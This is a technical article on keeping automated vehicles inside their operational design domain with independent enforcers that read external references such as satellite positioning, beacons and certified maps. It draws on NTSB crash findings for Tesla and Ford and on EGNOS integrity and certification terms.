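# Enforcing the operating area of a learned autonomous controller with an external certified reference

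## What an operating domain is and why an outside signal might guard it

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions its developers built it for, including where it may go, how fast, in what weather, and among what traffic. Test results and safety arguments apply to the vehicle under those conditions, and there is much less evidence about how it will behave outside them. Regulators therefore tie their approvals to the ODD.

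An old engineering idea is to have something separate enforce a limit on the system that might break it. For an automated vehicle, that would mean a separate device that reads an outside signal, such as satellite positioning, trackside beacons or certified map data, and stops the vehicle before it leaves its permitted area. How far anyone can trust such a device depends on the signal, how separate the device is from the driving software, and what happens when the signal fails. There is evidence on these points from drones, road vehicles and trains.

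### How the standards define the limits

The engineering association SAE International gives the usual definition for road vehicles in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a particular driving automation system. These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle for use only on a military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

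The same document grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 system drives by itself inside its ODD but relies on a person to take over on request. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe state without that help, and a Level 5 system is not restricted to an ODD. The ODD's limits matter most at Level 4, because there may be nobody on board to notice that the vehicle has crossed one.

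ISO's *Road Vehicles* (standard 34503, 2023) gives a format for writing an ODD. It sorts the conditions into scenery (everything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and zones), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The limits have to be objective. If a system works only in light rain, the developer should write that as less than 2.5 mm an hour. One limit may also depend on another, as when a top speed of 70 km/h drops to 40 km/h in rain. Zones may be geofenced, meaning enclosed by a virtual boundary on a map. Everything inside a zone included in the ODD is permitted unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so a carelessly drawn boundary also permits any alleys and car parks inside it.

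A single vehicle's operating domain can combine several kinds of limit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) includes Nuro's R3 delivery robot among the vehicles cleared for tests without a safety driver. As of March 2025, the R3 could run in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto, at any hour, at up to 45 mph, on dry or wet pavement, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. Only the list of cities is a limit on place, so a position fix can establish whether the vehicle is in one of those cities but not how dense the fog is.

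Some limits are harder to classify. According to The Hill's *California grants first permit for commercial use of self-driving cars to Nuro*, Nuro's first deployment permit covered parts of two counties, capped the vehicles at 25 mph, required fair weather, and allowed only streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less. With a good map, this last condition becomes a rule about place rather than speed, because it picks out a fixed set of streets.

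### Who checks the limits now

Automated driving systems mostly check themselves. SAE International leaves it to the system to determine when a change in conditions requires someone or something to take over. For example, a Level 3 highway system may have an operational design domain that requires clearly visible lane lines. If the paint is worn over a short stretch, the system continues by using a digital map and following the vehicle ahead. If the lines disappear for longer, it requests that the person in the driver's seat take over. This arrangement is reasonable because a vehicle that stopped at every patch of worn paint would be hazardous, but it means that the system that depends on the lines also determines whether it can drive without them.

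ISO describes much the same loop. The driving system perceives its surroundings, compares current conditions with the defined ODD, and starts a safe manoeuvre or hands over control if the vehicle is close to leaving it. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring. The standard gives developers an agreed way to write the limits, but its scope explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions it classifies, so it does not specify how well the vehicle must check them.

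California's current rules, approved on April 28, 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*), go further on paper. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating" autonomously outside the ODD, and must describe how the driving system reacts if a vehicle ends up outside anyway. The example reactions in the rules rely largely on a driver, remote staff or the driving system. If the vehicle's own software determines whether it is inside the area, the vehicle is incapable of operating autonomously outside it only while that software is right.

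### Why a learned controller makes a poor sole judge

A learned controller is the part of the vehicle that perceives, plans or steers using machine-learned models. Engineers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers in a very large set of examples, rather than writing rules for tasks such as recognising a kerb. The model then tends to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples, but training does little to determine its output for inputs that do not.

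A learned model can also give a wrong output a high confidence score when the input is unlike its training data. In a common design, the model divides a total score of one among the categories it has learned. If the camera shows something that belongs to none of them, the scores still have to add up to one, and nearly all of the total can go to a single wrong category. A model trained on dry streets might label a flooded underpass "road" with a score of 0.99. This is a particular problem for guarding an ODD because developers often draw its edge near the point where their data runs out, so the controller's judgement is least dependable where the ODD needs guarding.

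An error in the position estimate can take a vehicle out of its permitted area and also prevent the software from detecting that it has left. Suppose the vehicle locates itself by matching camera images against a stored map that covers only its permitted district. The estimate drifts, and the vehicle takes a wrong street that leads out of the district. The software still searches the map for the best match, so unless it rejects the match altogether, it will keep reporting a position inside the district.

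Breaches can also happen in other ways. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), a paper on keeping ground vehicles inside a geofence, lists faults that can carry a vehicle over its boundary: perception dropouts, drifting position estimates, stale or mismatched maps, planning failures, and weakened brakes or steering. It also lists human mistakes and attacks, including forged commands and manipulated satellite signals. If the planner picks a bad route while the position estimate stays correct, an ordinary geofence inside the driving software can catch the mistake. Drift and bad maps are harder to catch, and they are the main argument for an outside signal.

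Driving software often reads satellite positions already, but it blends them with camera and laser measurements, usually weighting each source by its estimated reliability. A wrong camera match with a high reliability estimate can therefore outweigh a correct satellite fix. Developers can also train a second model to flag unfamiliar inputs, but that model is learned too and needs its own evidence that it works.

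### Reference, enforcer and fallback

The alternative has three parts. An external reference is a signal or data set, produced outside the learned controller, used to establish position or permission. An enforcer is a separate device that compares the reference with the permitted limits and can override the controller. The fallback is the action taken when the enforcer intervenes. A road vehicle or train brakes, while a drone returns, lands or ends its flight. This design is related to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one. NASA's Safeguard device applies a similar idea to drones.

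In an example of how the parts work, a vehicle approaches the district line on a street that crosses it at a right angle. The line is a hard boundary, which means the vehicle must never cross it. The vehicle's speed is 25 mph (about 11 metres a second), the cap in Nuro's first permit. The other figures are invented for illustration.

1. The enforcer's own satellite receiver produces a position ten times a second, together with a position error bound of 5 metres. The bound is a distance that the true error exceeds without warning only with a stated small probability; aviation calls it a protection level.
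2. The enforcer looks up the line in its stored map and computes the distance to it, at this moment 40 metres.
3. It computes how much room the vehicle needs. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 15.6 metres. Half a second for the wait until the next fix, the computation and the build-up of brake pressure takes another 5.6. With the error bound the total comes to just over 26 metres, so the enforcer does nothing yet.
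4. Each new fix puts the vehicle about 1.1 metres closer. On the thirteenth, 1.3 seconds later, the distance has shrunk to 25.5 metres. The enforcer cuts the drive and applies the brakes.
5. If the fix was exact, the vehicle comes to rest about 5 metres short of the line. If the fix was wrong by the full 5 metres in the bad direction, the vehicle still stops inside, with less than half a metre to spare.

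The enforcer never uses the controller's estimate of the vehicle's position. Even if the controller places the vehicle two streets further inside the boundary, the brakes still come on. Testing whether the vehicle is inside the outline is not enough, because the vehicle has already crossed by the time the test fails. Yu and Scheidegger therefore divide a geofencing function into a stage that predicts a breach and a stage that acts on the prediction. They let only an onboard controller operate the brakes and steering, so an off-board service can request a stop but cannot execute one.

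Some early evidence suggests that a boundary of this kind can contain errors made elsewhere. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Muram and Punnekkat simulated autonomous haulers in a quarry where a central server assigns the routes. Fixed geofences still confined the haulers when the link to the server failed or when a hauler received an incorrect mission or path. The result supports the layout, but it comes from a simulation on a private site and concerns bad commands more than bad perception. It does not establish how reliable a real enforcer would be.

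The enforcer's stop is cruder than what a working driving system could manage. SAE International describes a Level 4 system that pulls onto the shoulder, turns on the hazard lamps and summons help. SAE uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a controlled stop wherever the vehicle happens to be. An enforcer that reads only position and a map cannot tell whether the shoulder is free, so it will usually stop the vehicle in its lane, regardless of the traffic behind. But pulling onto the shoulder requires a driving system that still functions, and the system may not be able to do this after a serious perception error.

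### Three assumptions and four measures of performance

The scheme works only if three assumptions hold.

The enforcer has to be independent of the learned controller, because a common-cause failure, a single event that disables both, would remove the benefit of having two. SAE International notes that a driving automation system may in practice share processing modules or operating code with other systems in the vehicle. A shared power supply, satellite receiver or map file carries the same risk. If a faulty update moves the district line 200 metres outward and both units load it, the enforcer will let the vehicle cross the real boundary. An independent enforcer can still include learned components. The one that Yu and Scheidegger tested in a driving simulator uses a neural network to predict how the vehicle responds to its controls, but not to determine the vehicle's position.

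Outside signals can also be wrong, so failures of the reference must be detected in time. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals and can shift a position by tens of metres while the receiver appears to work normally. ISO lists urban canyons, overhead wires and dense foliage as interference zones. An attacker can also broadcast false signals. An enforcer that accepts a wrong position may miss a real exit or brake when no exit has occurred.

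The third assumption is that the infrastructure is available when the vehicle needs it, including satellites in view, working beacons, and a data link for map changes. The link matters because permitted areas change at short notice. From July 2026, the California DMV requires manufacturers of light Level 4 and 5 vehicles to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message. A vehicle at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, and one that has lost its data link may never receive the new boundary.

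Navigation engineers have four words for how well a reference performs, and they keep them apart for good reason.

- Accuracy is how close the reported positions lie to the true ones in normal working: a receiver with a 95 per cent accuracy of 3 metres is within 3 metres of the truth nineteen times out of twenty.
- Integrity is the degree to which a reference can be trusted to be right or to warn in time that it is wrong: a receiver that jumps 50 metres beside a tower and keeps reporting as usual has failed in integrity, whereas one that raises an alarm within the permitted delay, the time to alert, has not.
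- Continuity is the likelihood that a service which works at the start of an operation will keep working to the end: a correction signal that drops out halfway through a ten-minute delivery breaks it.
- Availability is the share of time in which the reference meets its stated performance: a service that falls short for one hour in every hundred has an availability of 99 per cent.

Good accuracy alone is not enough to enforce a hard boundary, because a 95 per cent accuracy figure sets no limit on the error in the remaining 5 per cent of fixes. That limit has to come from integrity. A receiver that raises an alarm at the slightest disagreement between satellites will seldom give the enforcer a wrong position without warning, but its false alarms interrupt trips and reduce the time the vehicle can run. An operator whose vehicles stop several times a day for no visible reason will be tempted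 to make the alarm less sensitive, and the enforcer then offers less protection than was assumed when the system was approved.

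## Deciding which limits an outside signal can check

An enforcer can act only on conditions that its reference can establish. Before building anything, the developer has to go through each condition in the ODD and decide whether the enforcer should take it over.

### Three questions for each condition

An outside signal can check a limit only if a source outside the vehicle's perception system can establish whether the condition holds. A satellite receiver and a boundary map can establish that a vehicle is inside Palo Alto, but usually no such source can establish that a mattress is lying in its lane. The source may sit in the same vehicle, as a satellite receiver does, provided its output does not depend on the cameras, lasers and learned models that the enforcer guards against.

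The developer also has to consider how recent and how local the signal is. Suppose the ODD allows only light rain and the nearest weather station reports every ten minutes. A vehicle at 45 mph covers 12 kilometres between reports, and a heavy shower may be only a few kilometres across. The station's reading is therefore good evidence that a storm has reached the district, but not that a particular street is dry enough.

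Finally, somebody must be responsible for keeping the source correct. This is simplest for the permitted area. The regulator and the manufacturer agree on the boundary, so the approved map is right by definition, although a particular vehicle may hold an old copy. A speed-limit map copies signs that a highway department puts up, so when a road crew changes a sign, the map is wrong until its supplier updates it. Reports of road works from other drivers' phones may be more current than the map, but nobody guarantees their accuracy.

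A source that falls short on freshness or coverage can still be useful for withdrawing permission. If a highway department reports road works ahead, the enforcer has a good reason to keep the vehicle out, although the lack of a report doesn't show that the road is clear. The table applies the three questions to eight common conditions. Its entries describe typical sources, and a particular city or private site may have better ones.

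| Condition | Outside source | How fresh and how local | Who answers for it | Use to an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Satellite fix or beacon, plus the approved boundary map | Fix less than a second old, good to metres; boundary changes by order | Regulator and manufacturer for the boundary, positioning provider for the fix | Can permit and forbid |
| Road class | Position fix plus road map | Map may be months old, but road class seldom changes | Highway department, map supplier | Can permit and forbid, if the fix can separate parallel roads |
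| Speed | Satellite receiver for the vehicle's speed, map for the posted limit | Speed is immediate; the posted limit is as old as the map | Positioning provider, map supplier | Can enforce a fixed cap; posted limits only as well as the map follows the signs |
| Time of day | Clock in the satellite signal, sunset tables | Exact, and valid for the whole district | Satellite operator | Can permit and forbid |
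| Weather | Stations, radar, road sensors | Minutes old, often kilometres away | Weather service, highway department | Can close a district, cannot clear a street |
| Road works | Highway department notices, beacons at the site | From minutes to months old | Highway department, contractor | Can forbid; silence proves little |
| Lane markings | Earlier road survey | Months old; snow can cover paint within minutes | Map supplier for the survey, nobody for today's paint | Very little |
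| Obstacles | Roadside sensors at a few sites | Seconds old where they exist | Site operator, otherwise nobody | None on most roads |

A time-of-day limit is easy to check with an outside signal only if the ODD defines it by the clock. A limit to the hours between sunrise and sunset passes all three questions, but a limit on how dark the road may be does not, because a road can be dark at any hour, as in an unlit tunnel.

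Developers can sometimes make a condition easier to verify by checking it in advance. Nuro's 35 mph streets are one example. A survey team can also measure lane width, gradient and the sharpness of curves once, and list the roads that meet the limits. Until a road is rebuilt, the vehicle needs only its position and the list to check these conditions.

### Autopilot and the question of who decides

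Driver assistance has been used on US roads long enough to show what happens when a manufacturer does or does not enforce road class. These systems are SAE Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. Enforcement is less disruptive than in a driverless vehicle because the system can refuse to switch on, or hand control back to the driver, instead of stopping the car.

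On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system engaged hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, as the truck turned left across the highway. The car passed underneath the trailer, and its driver died. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's warnings. According to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*, the investigators also concluded that drivers were prone to use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.

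A map can show whether a highway has junctions where trucks turn across traffic, so Tesla could have checked road class. In comments on federal plans for automated vehicles, the NTSB (2021) wrote that existing Level 2 systems could assess a car's location and road type and determine whether the road suited the system. The dispute that followed was mostly about who should decide whether a road was suitable.

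After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions they designed it for (recommendation H-17-41). It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers had done so (H-17-38). The NTSB cannot order anyone to comply (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

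NHTSA (2018) replied that it planned no further action on recommendation H-17-38 and asked the NTSB to close it as acceptably answered. The regulator said it would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The NTSB objected that this meant waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA's test also misses systems designed to switch on almost anywhere, because they perform as designed even when a driver uses them on an unsuitable road.

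In February 2021 the NTSB listed H-17-38 as open with an unacceptable response. It rated the overall response to H-17-41 acceptable but Tesla's unacceptable. Neither rating appears to have changed since. The NTSB's web summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, lists closures as late as September 2024 but none for H-17-38. Its closure note beside H-17-41 seems to apply only to a companion recommendation, H-17-43. In March 2026 the board reclassified six older recommendations on vehicle automation, but not these two.

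The NTSB quotes Tesla as saying that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 driver assistance "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla seems never to have formally given this answer to H-17-41. The other five manufacturers described what they would do, but Tesla had not officially responded by late 2021, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

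Tesla's view has some merit, but it depends on the driver supervising. A Level 2 driver is legally and practically in charge, can see the road, and may have good reasons to use lane-keeping on a quiet highway that a map would exclude. But during the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of them. A driver who has stopped watching the road can't judge whether it suits the system. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash that the NTSB called very similar. This time the board named NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method as a contributing cause.

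### Hands-free systems that work only on mapped roads

General Motors, rather than the driver, decides where Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, can be used. The car compares its satellite position with a stored map of highways that GM has mapped in advance, and the driver can switch on hands-free mode only on those highways. This combines the limits on area and road class into a single list of roads, for which GM is responsible.

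The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a similar restriction in Ford's BlueCruise. Drivers can use the hands-free mode only on what Ford calls Blue Zone roads, which are highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps. Ford has a detailed map of these roads from an outside supplier, and they meet its criteria for lane width and curvature. The car's own sensors check other conditions, including whether lane markings are visible on both sides and whether the driver is looking ahead. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, has no restriction on road type and works at up to 113 mph.

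The NTSB called the Blue Zone restriction beneficial because it does not rely on drivers to obey a manual. It still falls short of the enforcer described earlier, since the map check is part of the manufacturer's own assistance system and only controls whether a feature is available. But it does restrict hands-free driving to suitable roads, which the NTSB had been requesting since 2017.

### Two fatal crashes on permitted roads

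Two crashes in early 2024 show that a position check can be correct and still not prevent a collision. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the vehicle braked. The crash in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24 killed one person, and the crash in Philadelphia on March 3 killed two. The NTSB confirmed that Ford had designated both stretches of highway as Blue Zones, so even perfect enforcement of the permitted area would not have stopped either car.

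The NTSB put the drivers' behaviour first among the causes. In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen and looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last five before the crash. In Philadelphia, alcohol and possibly cannabis had impaired the driver, who was probably also using her phone. In its response, Ford pointed to the driver's alcohol use and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", David Shepardson reported. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

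No outside source could have identified the obstacles. Maps do not show a car stopped in the left lane at three in the morning, so the outcome depended on the driver and on the Ford's camera and radar. In Philadelphia, the recorded data show that the combined camera and radar system registered no vehicle ahead from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before the impact. With 0.4 seconds left, it registered a stationary vehicle at 15 metres, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale where automatic braking requires 5.

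Road works and speed are harder to sort, because in the Philadelphia crash an outside source existed but was wrong. The crash happened in a long-term work zone where the highway department had cut the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. The department had also moved the lanes and put up signs, but the newest map data available to the Ford still gave the limit as 55.

Drivers could use BlueCruise with a speed control that reads the limit from both the map and, through a camera, the road signs, and gives priority to the camera when they disagree. They could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the control was off because the car was doing 71 to 72 mph, and with 45 mph signs in plain view the control would have held it to 65 mph at most. If the control had relied on the map alone, its ceiling would have been 75 mph, and it would have allowed the car's actual speed.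 An enforcer with the old map and no tolerance would have held the car to 55 mph, which is 10 mph too fast for the work zone but 17 mph below its crash speed.

In this case, the vehicle's own camera was probably a better source than the outside one. But if the enforcer read signs, it would depend on the kind of learned perception it is meant to guard against. It would be safer to let the camera lower the limit but never raise it above the map's figure. A misread sign could then slow the vehicle unnecessarily, but could not allow it to exceed the map's limit.

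Work zones did not by themselves switch off the hands-free mode. Lane closures or narrowing usually would, but the lanes in Philadelphia still met Ford's criteria at 11 feet wide instead of 12. The NTSB listed hands-free use in work zones with reduced speed limits among the deficiencies in Ford's design. It also criticised the 20 mph tolerance and the options to drive with the speed control off and to disable automatic emergency braking, although neither driver had disabled the braking.

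Tightening limits that an outside signal can check could have covered some of these weaknesses. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because it was concerned that signs and overpasses would trigger false braking. Yet it allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect this generation of automatic braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions, and it listed high speed and darkness among the difficulties. No outside source could have reported the stopped cars, but a satellite receiver can measure speed and a clock can show that it is night. A lower speed cap after dark in the ODD would have kept the hands-free mode out of conditions where its sensors were known to be weak.

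The NTSB recommended something close to this. It asked Ford to choose speed tolerances that reflect the system's capabilities and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds. The board found that the Ford's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the Philadelphia crash less severe at 45 mph than at 72. However, a cap would not have made the sensors reliable, and it would have made the system slower at night.

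### Learned monitors for the remaining conditions

The vehicle has to rely mainly on its own sensors for lane markings, obstacles and the weather on a particular street. One option is to train a separate model, a learned monitor, to predict when the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, cites two 2022 papers on this idea: *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* by Torfah and Seshia, and *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* by Torfah and colleagues.

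"Black-box" means that the monitor's designers do not need to understand how the controller works internally, only to run it and see when it fails. For a lane-keeping system, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. The designers state what counts as safe, for example staying within half a metre of the lane's centre.
2. They run the controller in a simulator through many combinations of rain, light, road shape and traffic, and record which runs stay safe.
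3. They choose the quantities that the monitor may use on the road. The simulator has the exact depth of every puddle, but a real vehicle does not, so the monitor has to work from things like speed, wiper setting and image brightness.
4. They train a model to predict from a short history of these quantities whether the controller is about to become unsafe.
5. They search for runs in which the monitor raised no alarm and the controller failed, add those runs to the training data, and train again.

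The designers learn this boundary from the controller's failures rather than writing down an ODD in advance, so the monitor may pick up combinations that nobody thought to list, such as low sun on a wet road just after a bend. But if the simulator never produces a condition, such as worn paint that reflects headlights, the monitor has no examples of it, and the controller may not either.

Because a vehicle should rarely leave its ODD, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. As an invented example, suppose a vehicle drives for 1,000 minutes and is outside its ODD for one of them. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of such minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others would be respectable for a learned model, but it would give the operator about ten false alarms for each real one. DLR, the German aerospace centre, has studied ODD monitoring for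 air taxis, where a false alarm may mean an unplanned landing.

The more basic weakness is that the monitor depends on the vehicle's own sensors. The Philadelphia crash provides two examples, although neither involved a Torfah-type monitor. The NTSB found that the forward camera's self-checks for blockage and similar faults reported normal values while the camera failed to register a hazard ahead. The driver-facing camera rated the driver as attentive with high confidence for the last five seconds before the crash.

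Investigators later reproduced the second error in a stationary car. When a driver held a phone at the top of the steering wheel and looked at it, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column and could not capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so more training on the same images would not have made the phone visible to the system.

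Designers can reduce this dependence by giving the monitor some outside inputs, such as the time, the position and the weather service's latest report. If mud covers the camera, the monitor can still use these inputs to determine that it is dark and that heavy rain has reached the district. But they cannot replace the camera for detecting worn paint or a stopped car. A developer can reasonably let such a monitor slow the vehicle or end a trip early. However, the lack of a warning from the monitor should not override the enforcer when an outside source shows that the vehicle is close to a hard boundary.

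## Choosing the reference and reading what its certificate covers

An enforcer can get its position from satellites (with or without corrections from the ground), local radio transmitters, or markers fixed to the site. Satellite positioning with corrections has the most official backing, but the authorities wrote its guarantees for aircraft, and they may not cover a receiver in a street even if it meets them in the air.

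### How each source fixes a position and how it fails

A satellite receiver works out its position from its distances to satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Three distances would be enough to fix a point, but the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, so it needs a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error as well. A timing error of ten billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 3 metres.

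EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023) lists sources of error in the measured distance to a satellite. (EUSPA is the EU's space programme agency, and EGNOS is its correction service for GPS.) Satellite clocks and orbits can be off, the atmosphere delays the signal, and buildings reflect it. The atmospheric error is larger for satellites near the horizon because their signals pass through more air. At 5 degrees above the horizon, the error from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, is about three times as large as for a satellite overhead, and the error from the lower atmosphere is about ten times as large.

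With plain satellite positioning, a receiver has little outside help in detecting a satellite clock that starts to drift. It can compare the satellites with one another, but a network of ground stations can detect the drift better because each station stands at a surveyed point, so its operators know its distance from each satellite and can measure the error. In wide-area augmentation, computers turn these measurements into corrections and error limits, and geostationary satellites relay them to receivers across a continent. EGNOS does this for Europe and WAAS for North America. Ground-based augmentation works similarly around a single airport, where a local station sends the corrections by radio. Neither system can correct the error from a signal reflected off a wall next to the vehicle, because the stations do not receive that reflection.

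Using several satellite systems at once does not solve this problem either. Dill, Young and Hayhurst point out in *SAFEGUARD*, their 2016 paper on the NASA device mentioned earlier, that all satellite systems share failure modes such as reflection, weak signals and blocked sky. They consider GPS adequate for many drone flights, particularly with augmentation, but not on its own among tall buildings or dense foliage. Motion sensors can bridge only short gaps in GPS because their errors grow with time.

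The NASA team chose Locata, a local radio system, as its second source. Locata measures distances to a network of ground transmitters, and the operator can add a transmitter where coverage is poor. Dill and colleagues wrote that several local systems had proved able to back up GPS within a limited area, whereas navigation by cameras, lasers or magnetic fields had not yet reached the reliability the team needed. But a parked truck can block a local radio signal, walls can reflect it, and if a mast moves after the survey, every position that relies on it will be slightly wrong.

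The simplest reference is a tag in the floor or road. When a vehicle passes over it, the tag transmits an identity number, and the enforcer looks up that number in a table of locations. Trains use trackside beacons in much the same way. The position is accurate to well under a metre at that moment, but between tags the enforcer has to estimate the distance travelled by counting wheel turns.

A tag can be missing, damaged or in the wrong place. The danger from a missing tag depends on what the designers made the tag mean. If a tag at the edge of the area means "stop", the vehicle will keep going when its tag reader misses it. If the vehicle may continue only while it keeps reading the tags it expects, a missed tag stops it. The second design is safer, although it causes more unnecessary stops.

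### The requirements for one kind of landing

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets requirements for satellite positioning in each phase of flight. One of the stricter sets is for a Category I precision approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down to about 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway. The table compares ICAO's figures with the EGNOS commitments in EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024). The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate without a warning.

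| Measure | ICAO requirement | EGNOS commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95 per cent) | 16 m | 3 m |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 10 to 35 m | 35 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds | Less than 6 seconds |
| Continuity risk | 8 in a million per 15 seconds | Under 100 in a million in the core of Europe, 100 to 500 in a million over most of its land area |
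| Availability | 99 to 99.999 per cent | 99 per cent over most of Europe's land area |

EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but misses the continuity requirement by a factor of about 12 at the edge of its best band and about 60 at the edge of the next. ICAO still lets local authorities publish approaches if they take measures to cope with the interruptions. An aircraft that loses the signal can abandon the approach and climb away.

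A road vehicle uses the signal for much longer than a landing aircraft does. A ten-hour shift contains 2,400 periods of 15 seconds. If the risk of an interruption is 100 in a million per period and interruptions are independent, about one shift in five would include at least one interruption. That risk is the highest that the EGNOS service commitment allows in the core of Europe. EUSPA says users can usually expect better, but an operator should still plan for the stops.

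The integrity risk adds up over a long shift. EUSPA states a related risk limit both per approach and per 150 seconds, so a ten-hour shift counts as 240 approaches. At the permitted risk, a single vehicle would have one unannounced failure in about 57 years of daily shifts, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every three weeks. Most of these failures would do no harm, because they matter only if the vehicle is also heading out of its area at the time. But a faulty correction reaches every vehicle in the region, so the failures may not be spread evenly across the fleet.

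The distances and delays also suit aircraft better than cars. An aircraft approaching a runway can tolerate an error of 40 metres, but the same error can put a car in the next street. A vehicle at 25 mph covers 67 metres in six seconds, so it could cross the boundary before the warning arrives.

### How a receiver computes its error bound

A receiver can't measure its own error, so it computes how large the error could plausibly be. The US standards body RTCA publishes the full method in its receiver standard DO-229, but a simplified example with invented figures shows the main steps.

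1. For each satellite, the receiver takes the broadcast limits on the remaining errors and adds standard allowances for the lower atmosphere and its own measurements. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.8 metres for clock and orbit, 1.0 for the ionosphere, 0.2 for the lower atmosphere and 0.6 for noise and reflections. The receiver squares them, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives 1.43 metres.
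2. It allows for the positions of the satellites. If they are well spread across the sky, distance errors have less effect on the position than if they are bunched together. With a geometry factor of 1.5, the standard deviation of the position is 2.1 metres.
3. It multiplies this by a number that depends on the permitted risk. EUSPA describes the bound as typically having a confidence level of one in ten million, on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. On such a curve, one error in ten million is more than 5.33 standard deviations from the centre. The position error bound is therefore 11.4 metres.
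4. It compares the bound with the alert limit. Since 11.4 is less than 40, the position is usable.

If buildings then block half the satellites and the geometry factor rises to 6, the bound grows to about 46 metres. This exceeds the alert limit, so the receiver has to declare the service unavailable, even if the position is correct. A real receiver gives each satellite its own weight and uses the worst horizontal direction, but the principle is the same.

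The bound depends on where the satellites are and how large their errors are assumed to be, not on the actual error in a given position. If a distance has an error that the allowances do not cover, the receiver can report a bound of 11 metres when its reported position is off by 30 metres.

Navigation engineers call a position misleading if its error exceeds the bound and the receiver gives no warning in time. They call it hazardously misleading if, in addition, the error is above the alert limit while the bound is below it, because the receiver then indicates that the position is safe to use. Published definitions of integrity risk differ on which of these events they count. EUSPA counts errors larger than the alert limit, while *Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity*, published in the magazine Coordinates, counts errors larger than the bound.

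This difference matters for an enforcer that adds the bound to its stopping distance, as in the district-line example. Suppose the bound is 11 metres and the error is 15. An aircraft with that error is still well within its 40-metre limit, but the enforcer has 4 metres less room than it calculated, which could put the vehicle over the line. A developer who uses an official integrity figure therefore has to check which kind of error it covers, because a figure for errors above 40 metres doesn't show that an 11-metre bound is equally reliable.

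### Three separate approvals

A supplier who calls a positioning system certified may mean the signal, the receiver or the boundary data, and approval of one does not extend to the others.

The company that runs EGNOS is a certified air navigation service provider. Its commitments apply within a defined area, to users with a suitable aviation receiver, as long as GPS meets its own specification. EUSPA says the safety service is meant for most kinds of transport, but leaves the authorities in each sector to set their own requirements. It considers non-aviation use to be outside the conditions of the service and gives those users no warranty. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life in force Reference Documents* lists a separate service definition for ships, published in March 2024, but none for road vehicles.

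EGNOS also has an Open Service that anyone may use, but EUSPA restricts it to purposes that have no impact on human safety. A shuttle operator in Europe can therefore receive EGNOS for free but cannot cite an official performance commitment in a safety argument. Although the broadcast is no worse for a shuttle than for an aircraft, the operator has to provide the evidence that it is good enough.

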